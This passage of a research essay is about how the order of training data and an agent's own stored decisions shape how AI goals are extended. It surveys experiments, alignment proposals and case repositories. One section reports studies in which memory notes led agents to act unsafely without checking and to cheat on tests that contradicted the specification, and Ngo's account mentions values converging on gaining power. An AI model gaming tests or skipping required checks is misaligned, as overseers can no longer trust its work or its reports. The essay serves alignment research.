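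It is unclear how often the order of the data affects the final model. Language models of many sizes and designs acquire induction heads, components that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, at around the same point in training. Late changes of this kind could also erase whatever features the model learned early. Path dependence probably varies between training methods too. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own outputs, often gives quite different results when only the random seed changes. It is harder to show that a method is not path dependent than to show that it is, because ruling out path dependence would require the resulting models to behave alike on practically every input.

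What a network learns first can affect its internal activity even when it doesn't block later learning. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report an easy feature (the value of one input) and a hard one (whether the sum of four other inputs was odd). Networks that learned the features in different orders could behave alike on new examples, but a feature tended to account for more of their internal activity if it was learned first. When the hard feature was learned first, the easy one still accounted for more activity, but by a smaller margin. The experiment did not test blocking, because the networks had to report both features, so neither made the other redundant.

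### The same examples and unfamiliar inputs

In the experiment closest to value extension, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks to accept or reject strings of brackets (*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*). Every string the networks had to accept had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was also properly nested, like "(())". Every string they had to reject failed both conditions. The networks could therefore succeed with either of two rules, counting the brackets or checking the nesting. The unfamiliar test strings, such as "())(", had equal numbers but bad nesting, so a network's answers to them showed which rule it was using.

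Li and colleagues trained each network design with three different shuffles of the training data and five sets of starting weights. All 270 networks judged at least 99% of the familiar kind of string correctly. On the unfamiliar strings, 66 networks accepted every one, as the counting rule implies, while 28 rejected at least 90%. The order of the data and the starting weights had about equally strong effects. Changing one of them often shifted accuracy on the unfamiliar strings by at least 10 percentage points, and the largest shift was more than 90 points.

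This is path dependence in the strict sense, since the networks still disagreed about new strings after seeing the same 200,000 training strings five times each. But the network's design limited the effect of order, since networks with a single layer did not learn the nesting rule under any shuffle.

LeDoux's own experiment produced a larger gap, under stranger conditions. He trained networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 9,973, using only 0.3% of the possible pairs. Four networks saw the same pairs equally often:

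- The first sorted the pairs into a pattern and repeated that order in every pass.
- The second repeated one random order in every pass.
- The third shuffled the pairs afresh for each pass, as is standard.
- The fourth sorted the pairs by their correct answers.

The networks trained with the patterned order and the repeated random order reached 99.5% accuracy on new pairs, one after 487 passes and the other after 659. With fresh shuffles, accuracy was 0.30% after 5,000 passes, and sorting by answer prevented learning altogether. LeDoux argues that the corrections from neighbouring examples add up when the neighbours stay the same and largely cancel when they change. The result comes from a toy task in one independent researcher's preprint, so it needs replication. The effect was also much smaller when data were plentiful. With the divisor 97 and about a quarter of all pairs, the freshly shuffled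 network learned too, and the fixed orders were only about 20% faster in a single run.

A data order may not have a consistent effect of its own. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) took the starting weights and data orders from ten training runs and tried all 90 new pairings. How well an original run had generalized after fine-tuning predicted almost nothing about how its order would perform with other starting weights, or its starting weights with other orders. The best run had starting weights and an order that happened to work well together. There was only one run for each pairing, so some of this may be noise. If this holds up, nobody could pick a good order without knowing the network's starting weights.

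Larger models trained on ordinary text look more stable. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) added 45 training runs to five existing ones, across five sizes of language model with up to 410 million weights. Runs of the same size differed in both starting weights and data order, but training generally followed a very similar course, apart from some outliers. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used versions of these models in which only the starting weights or only the data order varied. The kinds of text that contributed most to learning at each stage were broadly the same either way, though perhaps a little more sensitive to data order. Models that develop similarly on average can still disagree about unusual cases, so neither result rules out differences on unfamiliar inputs like those in the bracket experiment.

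### Curricula for language models

Random shuffles may be too similar to one another to reveal the effects of order. A shuffled stream contains much the same mixture of text at every stage, whereas a curriculum can put nearly all of one kind of text before another. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) compared random and sorted orders in pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. They cut a large collection of text into fixed samples and trained models on them in a random order and in three sorted orders, based on the age at which people learn the words, how common the words are, and how varied the verbs are. The models ranged from 14 million to 1 billion weights, and the main runs covered 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

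The effects were confined to a few abilities. On average, models trained with the verb curriculum scored about 9 points higher than models trained in random order on sentences with a displaced object, such as "I know what she bought". Models trained with the word-frequency curriculum scored about 14 points lower than the random-order models on phrases such as "at least" and "at most". The curriculum based on age of learning didn't consistently help or hurt on these grammar tests. Elgaar and Amiri conclude that order can preserve or damage particular abilities, not that their curricula improve performance overall.

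Reversing the verb curriculum for one small model removed much of the curriculum's advantage in accuracy, so the direction of the sorting mattered, not just the fact that the samples were sorted. But sorting by vocabulary also sorts by subject. The word-frequency order put more computer code early, more medical abstracts in the middle and more general web pages late, so the experiment doesn't show whether the difficulty of the language or the order of the subjects made the difference.

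The effects were smaller in larger models. The verb curriculum's gain on displaced objects was largest in models with up to 70 million weights and was gone at 410 million. All the models passed through the same broad phases of training, though they spent different lengths of time in each. This fits the idea that a larger network can learn a new pattern without losing an old one, but results from such small models are weak evidence about today's largest models.

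### Traces of the training order

A model may also retain information about when it learned something. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a language model with about a billion weights on six datasets in succession. Each contained questions and answers about a different group of famous people. They replaced the people's names with random strings so that the model could not rely on its earlier training. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from the model's internal activity which stage a name came from.

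The probes could tell names in the first stage from names in the last more than 90% of the time, including names they had not been trained on. When the researchers trained the model on one of the earlier datasets again, that dataset's names moved to the "most recent" end of the scale. After 30 more passes through all six datasets mixed together, the probes were still right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes on a model trained only on mixed data did no better than guessing, so the information came from the order of the datasets.

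This information may not affect what the model does. The trace could be like the diary of verdict dates, which no later decision draws on. Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned a model to name the training stage correctly about 80% of the time, so a model can at least learn to use the trace. They suggest that it might influence how models handle conflicting information, for example by leading them to favour whatever they learned last, but they did not test this.

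### Fine-tuning on one task after another

Fine-tuning on related tasks resembles a court's experience more closely, since each task could affect how the model handles the next. In *The Order Matters*, Keramati and Warschauer (2026) trained a language model to grade five parts of school essays. They compared training on the parts in the order they appear in an essay, training on all five shuffled together, and training a separate model for each part. The table gives F1 scores, a measure of accuracy where 100 is perfect.

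| Part of the essay | Separate models | Shuffled together | In sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | 62 | 7 | 62 |
| Position | 39 | 57 | 42 |
| Claim | 34 | 44 | 40 |
| Evidence | 42 | 65 | 65 |
| Conclusion | 12 | 80 | 87 |

Training in sequence gave the best result on conclusions and tied for the best on leads and evidence, but shuffling did better on positions and claims. Keramati and Warschauer take this as support for teaching the parts in their natural order, but the comparison does not establish that because they tried only one sequence. Training on conclusions first and leads last might have worked just as well.

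The identical scores for leads are also puzzling, because a model trained on four more tasks after leads would be unlikely to match a model trained on leads alone so exactly. The sequential model may have been tested on leads before it was trained on positions, in which case the scores don't show how well it could still handle leads at the end of training.

*Dual-Node NVIDIA DGX Spark over Tailscale* (2026) describes a small language model fine-tuned on reports about cyberattacks. Two versions of the training used the same material, repeated equally often, and differed only in the order set by a fixed shuffle. Their scores on one test were 13 points apart, but two runs of the same version could differ by as much as 10.8 points, so differences of a few points may be noise.

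### From skills to values

These experiments mostly measure skills and memory, not values. Whether a network checks brackets by counting them or by tracking their nesting has no moral significance, and a model can retain a trace of when it learned a name without any change in its values. The experiments show that order can affect how a network extends a rule to new inputs, but not that it affects which principles a model follows when the principles conflict.

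The nearest evidence concerns whether language models refuse harmful requests. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, continued pretraining a partly trained model with about a billion weights on 500 million tokens of ordinary web text and 500 million tokens of safety text, which contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and criticisms of those replies. Some copies of the model got the safety text first and others got it last. All of them then received the same training, which first taught them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and then rewarded generally helpful answers.

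That last stage made the models refuse less often. On three sets of harmful requests, the refusal rate fell by 3, 25 and 35 percentage points when the safety text had come last, and by 13, 44 and 51 points when it had come first. Putting the safety text first was little better than leaving it out. The two orderings used the same material, so the difference between them came from the order. As in the one-weight example, the most recent material had the most influence.

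Refusal is only a rough sign of a model's values. Lu and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot", although a second method gave similar results. Their main comparison was between models that saw only safety text at the end of pretraining and models that saw only web text. The safety-text models also refused harmless requests more often, and a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two groups' replies were. This looks more like a general readiness to refuse than a better understanding of harm.

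The final text's influence also depended on how much training came before it. When the safety text was about 1% of the size of the earlier training, it kept the refusal rate about 9 points higher than web text did. At 0.1% the difference was about 3 points, with wide variation between runs, and at about 0.01% there was almost no difference. A short stretch of text at the end of a very long pretraining run may therefore matter little.

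*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes an experiment that would address values more directly. Researchers would train a language model in two environments, one where human feedback teaches it to respect a rule and a sandbox where it learns to complete tasks, and would try both orders. They would then make completing a task more valuable than it ever was in training and check whether the model still obeyed the rule. They would also measure how much training in each environment it takes to undo the effects of the other.

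## An artificial agent that extends its own goals to unfamiliar situations

Training shapes an AI system's goals, but the system then has to apply them in situations its training did not cover. This worries some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably act according to human values. An agent, meaning a system that pursues goals, might decide an unfamiliar case, treat that decision as part of the goal, and judge later cases by it. Its early decisions would then affect what it ends up pursuing, even without further training.

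The argument has four premises:

1. The agent's goal leaves some unfamiliar cases open.
2. The agent decides an open case partly by comparing it with its own earlier decisions.
3. It keeps the new decision in a form that influences later ones.
4. It does not reopen the decision.

If all four hold, the order of the cases can change what the goal comes to mean, but only when the cases also conflict, as the judgments in List's model did. The argument draws on two accounts of how an AI system's goals might develop, though neither is mainly about order.

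### Ngo: several values become one

In *Value systematization* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes how an agent comes to represent its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one, much as Newtonian mechanics became a special case of general relativity. His clearest human example is utilitarians, who start with much the same moral intuitions as other people but come to care mainly about maximizing welfare. That goal covers many of those intuitions and also applies to cases the intuitions don't settle.

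Ngo thinks the process balances simplicity against conservatism, by which he means preserving the values the agent already has. Utilitarians give up a lot of conservatism, while someone who extends her concern for the people around her to a much wider circle gives up less.

Ngo expects advanced AI systems to begin with values closely tied to whatever earned reward in training. A system that values curiosity, access to more tools and stockpiling resources might reinterpret all three as forms of gaining power over the world. One that values human morality and coordinating with other AIs might arrive at benevolence towards other agents. So the result can be good, but he considers it hard to predict. He also thinks novel situations might trigger this reinterpretation, much as a politician who promises to govern well may think seriously about what she wants to do with power only after she wins.

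Ngo imagines an agent that brings all but one of its values under a single broader value. The remaining value then makes the whole set disproportionately complex, so the agent may discard it. Ngo does not claim that the order of cases matters, but if the first unfamiliar cases influence which values the agent groups together, they may also influence which one it discards.

One commenter on Ngo's post objected that an agent has no reason to replace its values with a simpler value that generates them. The agent could instead, the commenter argued, use the simpler value as a shortcut and periodically check the results against its original values. Ngo replied that the original values are often too vague to check against, and gave people's conflicting judgments about the trolley problem as an example.

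Another commenter suggested that an agent could handle such conflicts by adding special cases, such as "in this situation, rule X wins over rule Y". This resembles what courts do in the reason model of precedent, where the order of two conflicting cases can determine the outcome of both. So the argument about order could hold even if Ngo is wrong about simplicity. He agrees that his account is very speculative.

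### Armstrong: the concepts in a goal come apart

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, starts from the concepts in a goal. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short introduction he co-wrote, gives the example of death. People once defined death as the heart stopping, which worked because a stopped heart came with permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain. Modern surgery made it possible to stop a heart without the other two. A police AI that still used the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons.

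Model splintering happens when the world, or the agent's understanding of it, changes so much that the agent's old concepts no longer fit. Concept extrapolation means extending a concept to the new conditions while preserving as much of its meaning as possible, and it is called value extrapolation when the concept is a value or goal. In *concept extrapolation key posts*, a guide to his posts, Armstrong describes solving concept extrapolation as necessary and almost sufficient for aligning AI.

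A concept may have more than one successor. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong says that the everyday idea of temperature has at least two, a quantity in physics and the feeling of being hot or cold. He also doubts that people who discarded the idea of legal equality and rebuilt it from their feelings about fairness would end up with anything very close to the original. Armstrong's *“Generalised” models* gives the example of a Croatian, communist Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s, whose preferences were strong but underdefined. Once Yugoslavia broke up, such a person could no longer be loyal to both Croatia and Yugoslavia in the old way.

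Armstrong proposes that an agent should notice when features that used to go together have separated, and then generate several candidates for what its goal might mean. In one test, every image of a smiling person in the training data had "happy" written on it, and all other images had "sad". When the system is shown a smiling person with "sad" written on the image, it should consider both the expression and the text as possible goals.

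The agent could then ask people which candidate they meant, or combine the candidates conservatively, for example by scoring an outcome on each candidate and adding the logarithms of the scores. With two candidates, an outcome that scores 5 on both gets about 3.2, while one that scores 9.9 and 0.1 gets about 0, although both pairs total 10. The agent therefore avoids outcomes that are terrible on any candidate. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, pointed out that this fails if the candidates are exact opposites. Armstrong agreed that it struggles with opposed values and called it a placeholder.

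Another of his examples shows how order can matter. Suppose an agent learns to count red objects in a place where all red objects are cubes and all cubes are red, and it can detect only colour. If it moves to a place where colour and shape vary independently, and later gains the ability to detect shape, it continues to count red objects. If it gains that ability before it moves, it discovers that its task could have been to count either red objects or cubes. Armstrong recommends comparing each new situation directly with the training situation instead of with the latest extension of the goal. That would reveal the ambiguity whichever order the changes came in, just as a casuist could expose a doubtful chain of exceptions by returning to the original paradigm case.

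More ambitiously, Armstrong wants the agent's changes to look in retrospect like Bayesian learning about a fixed goal, which would make the order of evidence irrelevant in the end. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) describes a related ideal, an "uninfluenceable" learning process, in which the goal the agent learns depends only on its environment, not on its actions. But he also denies that human value has a true essence to discover. Designers would therefore have to decide in advance what counts as evidence about the goal, and that decision may be as hard as extending the goal.

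### One goal, two sequences

In a hypothetical example, a hospital trains an agent to protect patients' privacy. The agent learns to release statistics that cannot harm anyone and to withhold records that patients have asked it not to share. In training, every disclosure that a patient refused could also have harmed that patient, so the agent could not tell from the examples whether the refusal or the harm mattered.

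Two unfamiliar requests then arrive. In the research case, a historian wants the records of patients who died long ago and left no instructions. In the emergency case, another hospital is treating an unconscious man and needs his psychiatric record to choose a safe drug, but he once told staff not to show it to anyone.

If the agent judges each request on its own, it releases the records for research because that request resembles the one for harmless statistics. It withholds the record in the emergency because that request resembles the ones it refused earlier. Order may change these verdicts, depending on what the agent stores.

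| Stored after each case | Research, then emergency | Emergency, then research |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | releases research records, withholds emergency record | the same |
| The verdict and the exact facts | releases research records, withholds emergency record | the same |
| A general reading of the goal | releases both | withholds both |

In the last row, the agent that starts with research concludes that privacy means preventing harm to patients. It releases the emergency record too, because doing so would prevent harm. The agent that starts with the emergency concludes that only patients may release their records. The dead patients never released theirs, so the agent gives the historian nothing.

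The sequences therefore end differently only if the agent stores a broader reading than the first case required, like a court that states its reason too broadly, and gives that reading more weight than its training examples. The difference would then affect other requests. If a company later wants to use living patients' scans to improve a diagnostic tool, without asking them but with no risk of harm, the first agent will agree and the second will refuse.

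An agent that considered both requests before storing anything might find a better reading, on which a patient's refusal is binding but silence is not, provided nobody is harmed. That would preserve the verdict reached on each request alone. The agent might instead release a record only when both of the original readings allow it. This apparently cautious rule would withhold both sets of records whichever request came first, which could kill the patient in the emergency.

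### Do goals really leave cases open?

A capable model has been trained on a great deal of writing about privacy, including laws and hospital policies that may cover both requests. It might correctly predict what the hospital would want, or have instructions to ask when it can't. Armstrong himself thinks that some concepts have only one reasonable successor.

However, current models do not reliably infer what people want from examples. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) tested this by pairing a deeper value with a superficial preference, then separating them. Models of every size, from every developer tested, tended to follow the superficial preference, choosing the deeper value less often than chance even when explicitly told to use it. The examples allowed two readings, as the hospital's did. But a model that consistently favours one reading will favour it whatever the order of the cases, so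 ambiguous examples alone do not make a case open in the sense the argument depends on.

A verdict that changes for no good reason is a better sign that a case is open. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that swapping the answer options in highly ambiguous moral scenarios reversed a model's verdict in 14.3% of pairs. After the model was trained on moral arguments that it graded itself, the figure fell to 6.6%. In a different test, however, the trained model sided with whichever person was narrating about as often as before (44.0% against 45.3%). These results suggest that some moral cases are open for these models and may remain open even when a model becomes more decisive.

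### Do agents follow their earlier decisions?

An agent that understands its goal could apply it directly to each case. It might look at its earlier decisions to save time, without letting them change its answer.

Stored decisions influence language-model agents. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that the more closely a new task resembles one in memory, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output. This helps if the stored decision was good, but agents also repeat their mistakes. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) found that biased memories made every model tested choose worse settings when using software tools, while neutral memories had much less effect.

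These studies concern practical tasks more than values. In *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025), nine models judged a series of five moral dilemmas and could see their earlier choices as they went. The experimenters tracked how the models' preferences among values such as care, fairness and loyalty changed. But the dilemmas also changed at each step, so the earlier choices may not have caused any shift in preferences.

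*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested order more directly. Language models decided which of two patients should receive a kidney, and the researchers repeated the series in a different order. Some choices changed, all but one of them in cases where the patients had different numbers of dependents. The models' general priorities among the patients' attributes did not clearly change. Similarly, in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's second trolley study, order affected verdicts but not philosophers' endorsement of a principle.

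### What do agents keep?

A language model normally retains nothing from a conversation after it ends, because using the model does not change its weights. But many agents now write notes and read them in later sessions, so earlier conversations can still affect later ones.

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when such notes come from harmless requests. An agent did a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, and asked the user to confirm. The user told it to stop asking, and the agent usually made a note of this. In a new session, it faced simulated high-stakes tasks where it should have checked before acting. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in less than 1% of trials. With notes, Sonnet did so in 66–81% of trials and Opus in 35–58%, depending on the type of task. All the notes came from coding,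 but they affected everyday tasks about as much as coding tasks.

Most of the notes resembled the last row of the privacy table. Liang and colleagues compared 599 notes with the users' instructions and found that 93% were broader than what the user had said. One read, "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". When agents received a transcript of the original conversation instead of notes, which is closer to storing the exact facts, the two models acted unsafely in 10–60% of trials. Transcripts therefore helped but did not solve the problem, since agents could still infer a broader rule from them. On tasks where the agent worked through a batch of items, transcripts were sometimes as harmful as notes.

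Those notes recorded a user's wishes, not the agent's own decision about an open case. Another experiment comes closer to testing such a decision. Agents correctly updated outdated software tests without being told to change them, and in their notes they often described this as a general procedure. They then worked on tasks whose tests contradicted the specification, so passing the tests meant cheating. The notes raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74% but barely affected Claude Fable 5's. The notes also increased cheating more in the stronger Sonnet and Opus models, so greater ability alone does not seem to prevent the problem.

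This is good evidence that agents keep decisions and extend them too far, but the experiments compared agents with and without memories and did not vary the order of the memories. Two of the memories would suit a test of order. In one, a user in distress asked for kindness, and Sonnet 4.6 later preferred the user's weaker poem 55% of the time, compared with 21% without the memory. In the other, a user complained that uncritical feedback had caused harm, and Opus 4.7 later found flaws in 60% of sound arguments, compared with about 1% without the memory. Researchers could give an agent both conversations in each order and compare how it judges the same work afterwards.

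### Would a capable agent reopen its decisions?

The most serious objection to the whole argument is that a capable agent doesn't have to consider cases one at a time. The privacy agent could imagine an emergency before storing its decision about research, and judge the two cases together. It could also run copies of itself through many cases in different orders, which no philosopher can do. If the copies disagreed, the agent would know that its answer depended on the order, and could store a narrower decision or ask the hospital.

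This would probably catch many order effects, but only for cases the agent can imagine. Someone defining death in 1900 would have had little reason to consider heart transplants. Finding that two sequences lead to different commitments also doesn't show which sequence to follow. This is again the dispute over several end points in reflective equilibrium.

The agent would also have to want to check. Ngo describes someone who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, and then lies whenever it is useful. By that person's new values, the change was an improvement. An agent that has concluded that privacy only means preventing harm may similarly see no reason to reconsider. But Ngo expects early advanced systems to be more conservative than people about changing their values, which would give them a reason to check a new reading before adopting it.

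Whether current agents can reopen decisions depends largely on how people design their memories. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates how an agent that repeatedly summarizes its own notes can turn "I like mild spicy food" into "likes spicy food" and then "loves very spicy food". It suggests periodically comparing the notes with a record the agent cannot alter. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) describes a system that links each stored lesson to the evidence behind it, so the agent can check whether the lesson applies to a new task. Designs like these make it hard to claim that agents in general cannot reopen their decisions.

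Reopening a decision may not undo its effects. *Layered Mutability* (2026) reports a small experiment in which two models' responses remained almost as far from the originals after a self-edit was reversed as they had been with the edit in place. According to the study, memories the agent had accumulated in the meantime could explain this, but so could the way the difference was measured. *Ah Motiva 2* (2025), an essay on how values relate to novelty, argues that a human value is not a separate part of the mind, though it allows that a more cleanly designed mind might keep its values separate. If an artificial agent's values are as entangled as ours, the hospital could not simply delete the note containing the agent's first reading of privacy. It would also have to find every later note that relied on that reading.

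## Repositories of decided cases for guiding AI systems

An agent that writes its own notes may carry forward decisions that no person has checked. Some researchers would instead give AI systems a case repository, a collection of cases with verdicts that a system consults when it encounters a new case. People supply the verdicts, anyone can inspect them, and one collection can serve many models. Whether the order of cases affects such a repository depends mostly on how its managers handle new cases as they arrive.

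### How to build a repository

*Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes a four-step process, using legal advice as its example. A case is a question someone might ask a chatbot, and the verdict is a judgment about which kinds of reply are appropriate.

The process starts with a small set of "seed" cases. Feng and colleagues collected 33, many of them from a Reddit forum for legal questions. In one, the owner of a mobile game company with millions of American users says the company sells user data and runs advertisements, and asks what its legal strategy should be.

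Experts then identify the details that matter. Feng and colleagues held six online workshops with 20 legal experts, mostly practising lawyers. The experts considered five kinds of reply to each case: a warning that the question violates the chatbot's content policy, a refusal that recommends a professional, a general answer, a specific answer that cites particular laws, and a follow-up question. They chose the replies they would be happy for a member of the public to receive, and explained which facts had influenced them. Feng and colleagues call these facts key dimensions. For the game company, they included where it operates, whether children play the games, and whether the advertisers also collect data.

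In the third step, a language model varies each seed case along one dimension. Feng and colleagues asked GPT-4 for three versions of the game company's question that differed in what the advertisers do. In the first version the advertisers collect no data, in the second they collect data but keep it to themselves, and in the third they share it with the company.

Finally, members of the public judge the cases. Each crowd worker rates all five replies to a case from 1 to 5 on how appropriate they are and how likely they are to harm the worker or anyone else who asks the same question. Workers can also correct a case or create new variations, which others then rate. Corrections matter because a case makes a poor precedent if it lacks a crucial detail or if nobody has a firm view on it. Feng and colleagues were still looking for a way to tell when they had enough ratings.

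When a new question arrives, the system would find similar cases and give the kind of reply that people had judged appropriate for them. Feng and colleagues do not specify the details of this step and report no test of a repository on a model.

### Why cases and not only principles

The main alternative is to write down general principles. In Constitutional AI, for instance, developers train a model to follow a list of them. Feng and colleagues object that broad aims such as being helpful, honest and harmless don't determine what a system should do when values conflict, or when communities have different values. They also worry that a single set of principles may impose one group's outlook on everyone. They present cases as a complement to principles, much as medical students learn from both textbooks and patients.

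The game company's question shows what cases can add to principles. A principle that a chatbot should help people without replacing their lawyer allows either a general or a specific answer. Ratings for the three variations would show whether people think the advertisers' behaviour should change the reply.

But the ratings don't come with reasons. Two workers can give the same score because of different details, so a system that extends their verdict to another case has to guess which detail mattered. The variations help, since a difference in ratings between two versions probably comes from the detail that changed. The comparisons are not perfectly controlled, though, because GPT-4 also reworded the owner's question each time.

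### Precedents tested against written guidelines

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, supplied a procedure for using stored cases and tested it. It has three steps:

1. Retrieve the 15 past cases most similar to the new one, using a numerical measure of how close two texts are in meaning.
2. Decide separately for each whether it is a precedent for the new case or does not apply.
3. Adopt the most common verdict among the precedents. If there is a tie, or no precedent applies, follow the closest case.

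They tried this on two tasks. In the first, participants decided whether to keep or remove comments from three Reddit communities, and a decision was correct if it matched the one the community's moderators had made. In the second, participants rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. The correct answer was the average rating, rounded to a whole number, from an earlier group of raters with similar experience of toxic posts. The study had 35 participants from Reddit and 60 from a survey platform. Some worked from precedents and others from written guidelines, and GPT-4 Turbo did the same tasks with each.

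The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the decisions were with precedents than with guidelines.

| Group whose judgments were the standard | People | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who had seen toxic posts but not been targets | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Raters who had seen toxic posts and been targets | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| Coronavirus forum | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Games forum | 16.0 | 32.9 |
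| AmItheAsshole, a forum for judging personal conflicts | 3.3 | 10.6 |

All the differences except those in the last row were statistically significant. Chen and Zhang suggest that precedents helped less on AmItheAsshole because its moderators tolerated a lot of ambiguity, so there was less for precedents to clarify.

These gains are large, but they don't show that cases are inherently better than rules. The precedents came from the same groups whose judgments set the standard, while both groups of toxicity raters had one general set of guidelines. The precedents therefore gave participants information about the particular group, which the guidelines lacked. Rules based on the same past decisions might have worked as well. Some of the human results also rest on very few cases, such as the ten comments participants judged from the coronavirus forum.

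Chen and Zhang also tested whether precedents have to be binding. After choosing precedents, participants made their own final decisions, which did not have to follow them. In four of the five groups, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on guidelines. In those four, only the automatic vote among the chosen precedents improved accuracy. The exception was again AmItheAsshole, where free decisions were 20 points more accurate than decisions based on guidelines.

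The number of retrieved cases had a less consistent effect. Chen and Zhang simulated smaller retrievals by ignoring the less similar cases. Accuracy levelled off at three cases for one group and five for another, but was still rising at ten for the games forum. Retrieving only one or three cases gave unpredictable results, perhaps because a small change in how similarity was measured could then exclude the relevant precedent.

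### What case-based alignment borrows from common law

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) argues that judges and AI models face the same problem of applying general standards to situations that nobody described in advance. Both do so by extending past patterns, which judges draw from precedents and models from training data. If several extensions fit equally well, a judge chooses among them by considering justice or policy. Alignment researchers similarly try to give models values that can override the most probable answer, for example when a user asks how to make anthrax.

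Caputo compares Constitutional AI to Dworkin's view that judges should interpret the law in light of its underlying principles. He compares case-based methods to the work of the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who describes legal reasoning as mainly analogy. Sunstein also points out that people can often agree on a result without agreeing on a theory that justifies it. A repository could take advantage of this, because crowd workers who would never agree on a list of principles may still agree that a particular reply is acceptable.

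Case-based alignment takes from common law the idea that a vague standard becomes clearer as people apply it to varied cases, and that those applications should constrain later ones. Caputo points out that a precedent can serve either as an example or as a source of a rule. The repositories described so far use cases mostly as examples. Like the result model of precedent, they keep outcomes without the public's reasons, so they avoid the order effects that arise when an early court states its reason too broadly. But they also lack much of the procedure that lets courts correct themselves. Nobody argues that a retrieved case differs from the new one, and nobody can appeal. Chen and Zhang acknowledge that a court would deliberate further when precedents conflict, whereas their procedure takes a vote.

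Caputo's comparison is also incomplete with respect to order. Later judges can draw on a judge's reasons for deciding a case, but a model's answer normally has no effect on its next conversation. A repository can make the model more like a judge in this respect by storing its answers.

### Building a machine's norms one decision at a time

Canavotto and Horty proposed another kind of repository in *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning* (2022). Their proposal uses the reason model, in which each decision ranks some reasons above others and later decisions must be consistent with that ranking.

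*Towards a generalized Reason Model* (Thölke, 2024) proposes guiding AI systems with a repository of decided cases. Programmers can write norms by hand in a logical language, which makes the system's reasoning easy to check but takes far too long for a large body of norms. Machine learning can pick up norms from data, but the result is hard to inspect. Under the proposal, a system would first gather individual decisions, by observing people or by using machine learning to extract the facts from documents. A separate program would then work out how those decisions constrain new ones. Because each decision is simple to record, the collection could grow automatically and people could still check it.

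Suggested uses for repositories of decided cases include guiding a robot that looks after children and choosing between possible recipients of a donated organ. In a summary that Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues published in *Normative Reasoning for AI*, Canavotto describes norms built up in a way that is "piecemeal, distributed, and responsive to particular circumstances".

"Distributed" means that many people contribute. Thölke emphasizes that if the robot learns from several families, their decisions will almost certainly conflict. Suppose one family lets a child play outside although he hasn't finished his homework, and another doesn't. If the robot records both decisions, it ends up with the same contradictory collection whichever came first, and it can use Canavotto's method for reasoning with inconsistent precedents. If it instead rejects any decision that contradicts an earlier one,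 whichever family decided first sets the rule for both.

Canavotto published a longer treatment of inconsistent precedents in 2025. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) adds an ethics module to an agent that learns from rewards. Following Horty's theory, the module reasons with a learned set of normative reasons, so it retains a theory rather than a file of cases. The Vienna research fund WWTF is supporting a project led by Horty and two colleagues to translate large bodies of norms, such as traffic regulations, into a form that AI systems can use and explain. This work is mainly about how machines should represent norms and reason with them, which is a separate question from whether a growing collection of cases would end up different if the decisions had come in another order.

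### Two ways for a repository to grow

The answer depends on how new verdicts arise. In an independent repository, people judge each case without seeing the verdicts on the others. If S is the repository and h(c) is people's verdict on case c, adding the case gives

U(S, c) = S ∪ {(c, h(c))}

where ∪ means that the new case and its verdict join the collection. The verdict h(c) is the same whatever S contains, so the repository meets the condition of commutativity, as Bayesian updating does.

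In a self-extending repository, the system decides a new case by consulting the stored ones, and then stores its decision as a further precedent:

U(S, c) = S ∪ {(c, f(c, S))}

Here the verdict f(c, S) depends on what the repository already contains, so the order of the cases can change both the verdict and anything that later relies on it.

The fourth step of Feng and colleagues' process comes close to an independent repository, but a worker who rates several cases in one sitting may judge a later one differently after an earlier one, as people do with trolley problems. Giving each worker the cases in a different random order would stop any single order from shaping the whole collection, but individual ratings would be just as sensitive to earlier cases. Order can also affect which cases the repository contains. The dimensions an expert workshop settles on may depend on who speaks first,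 and those dimensions determine which variations the language model writes.

Chen and Zhang's repository was also independent of case order. They used a fixed random sample of past human decisions as precedents and added no new verdicts. GPT-4 Turbo assessed each precedent in a separate prompt with no memory of the others, so the sequence of test cases could not influence its answers.

Either project could become a self-extending repository, though neither set out to build one. Feng and colleagues expect that some new questions will have no close precedent and will need to be added to the repository. They want experts and the public to keep contributing, and if those people judged the new questions afresh, the repository would remain independent. But a popular chatbot receives far more questions than people can judge, and the obvious shortcut is to let the system answer from precedent and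 save its answers. Chen and Zhang's procedure would only need to save its output to become self-extending.

### How early answers can outvote people

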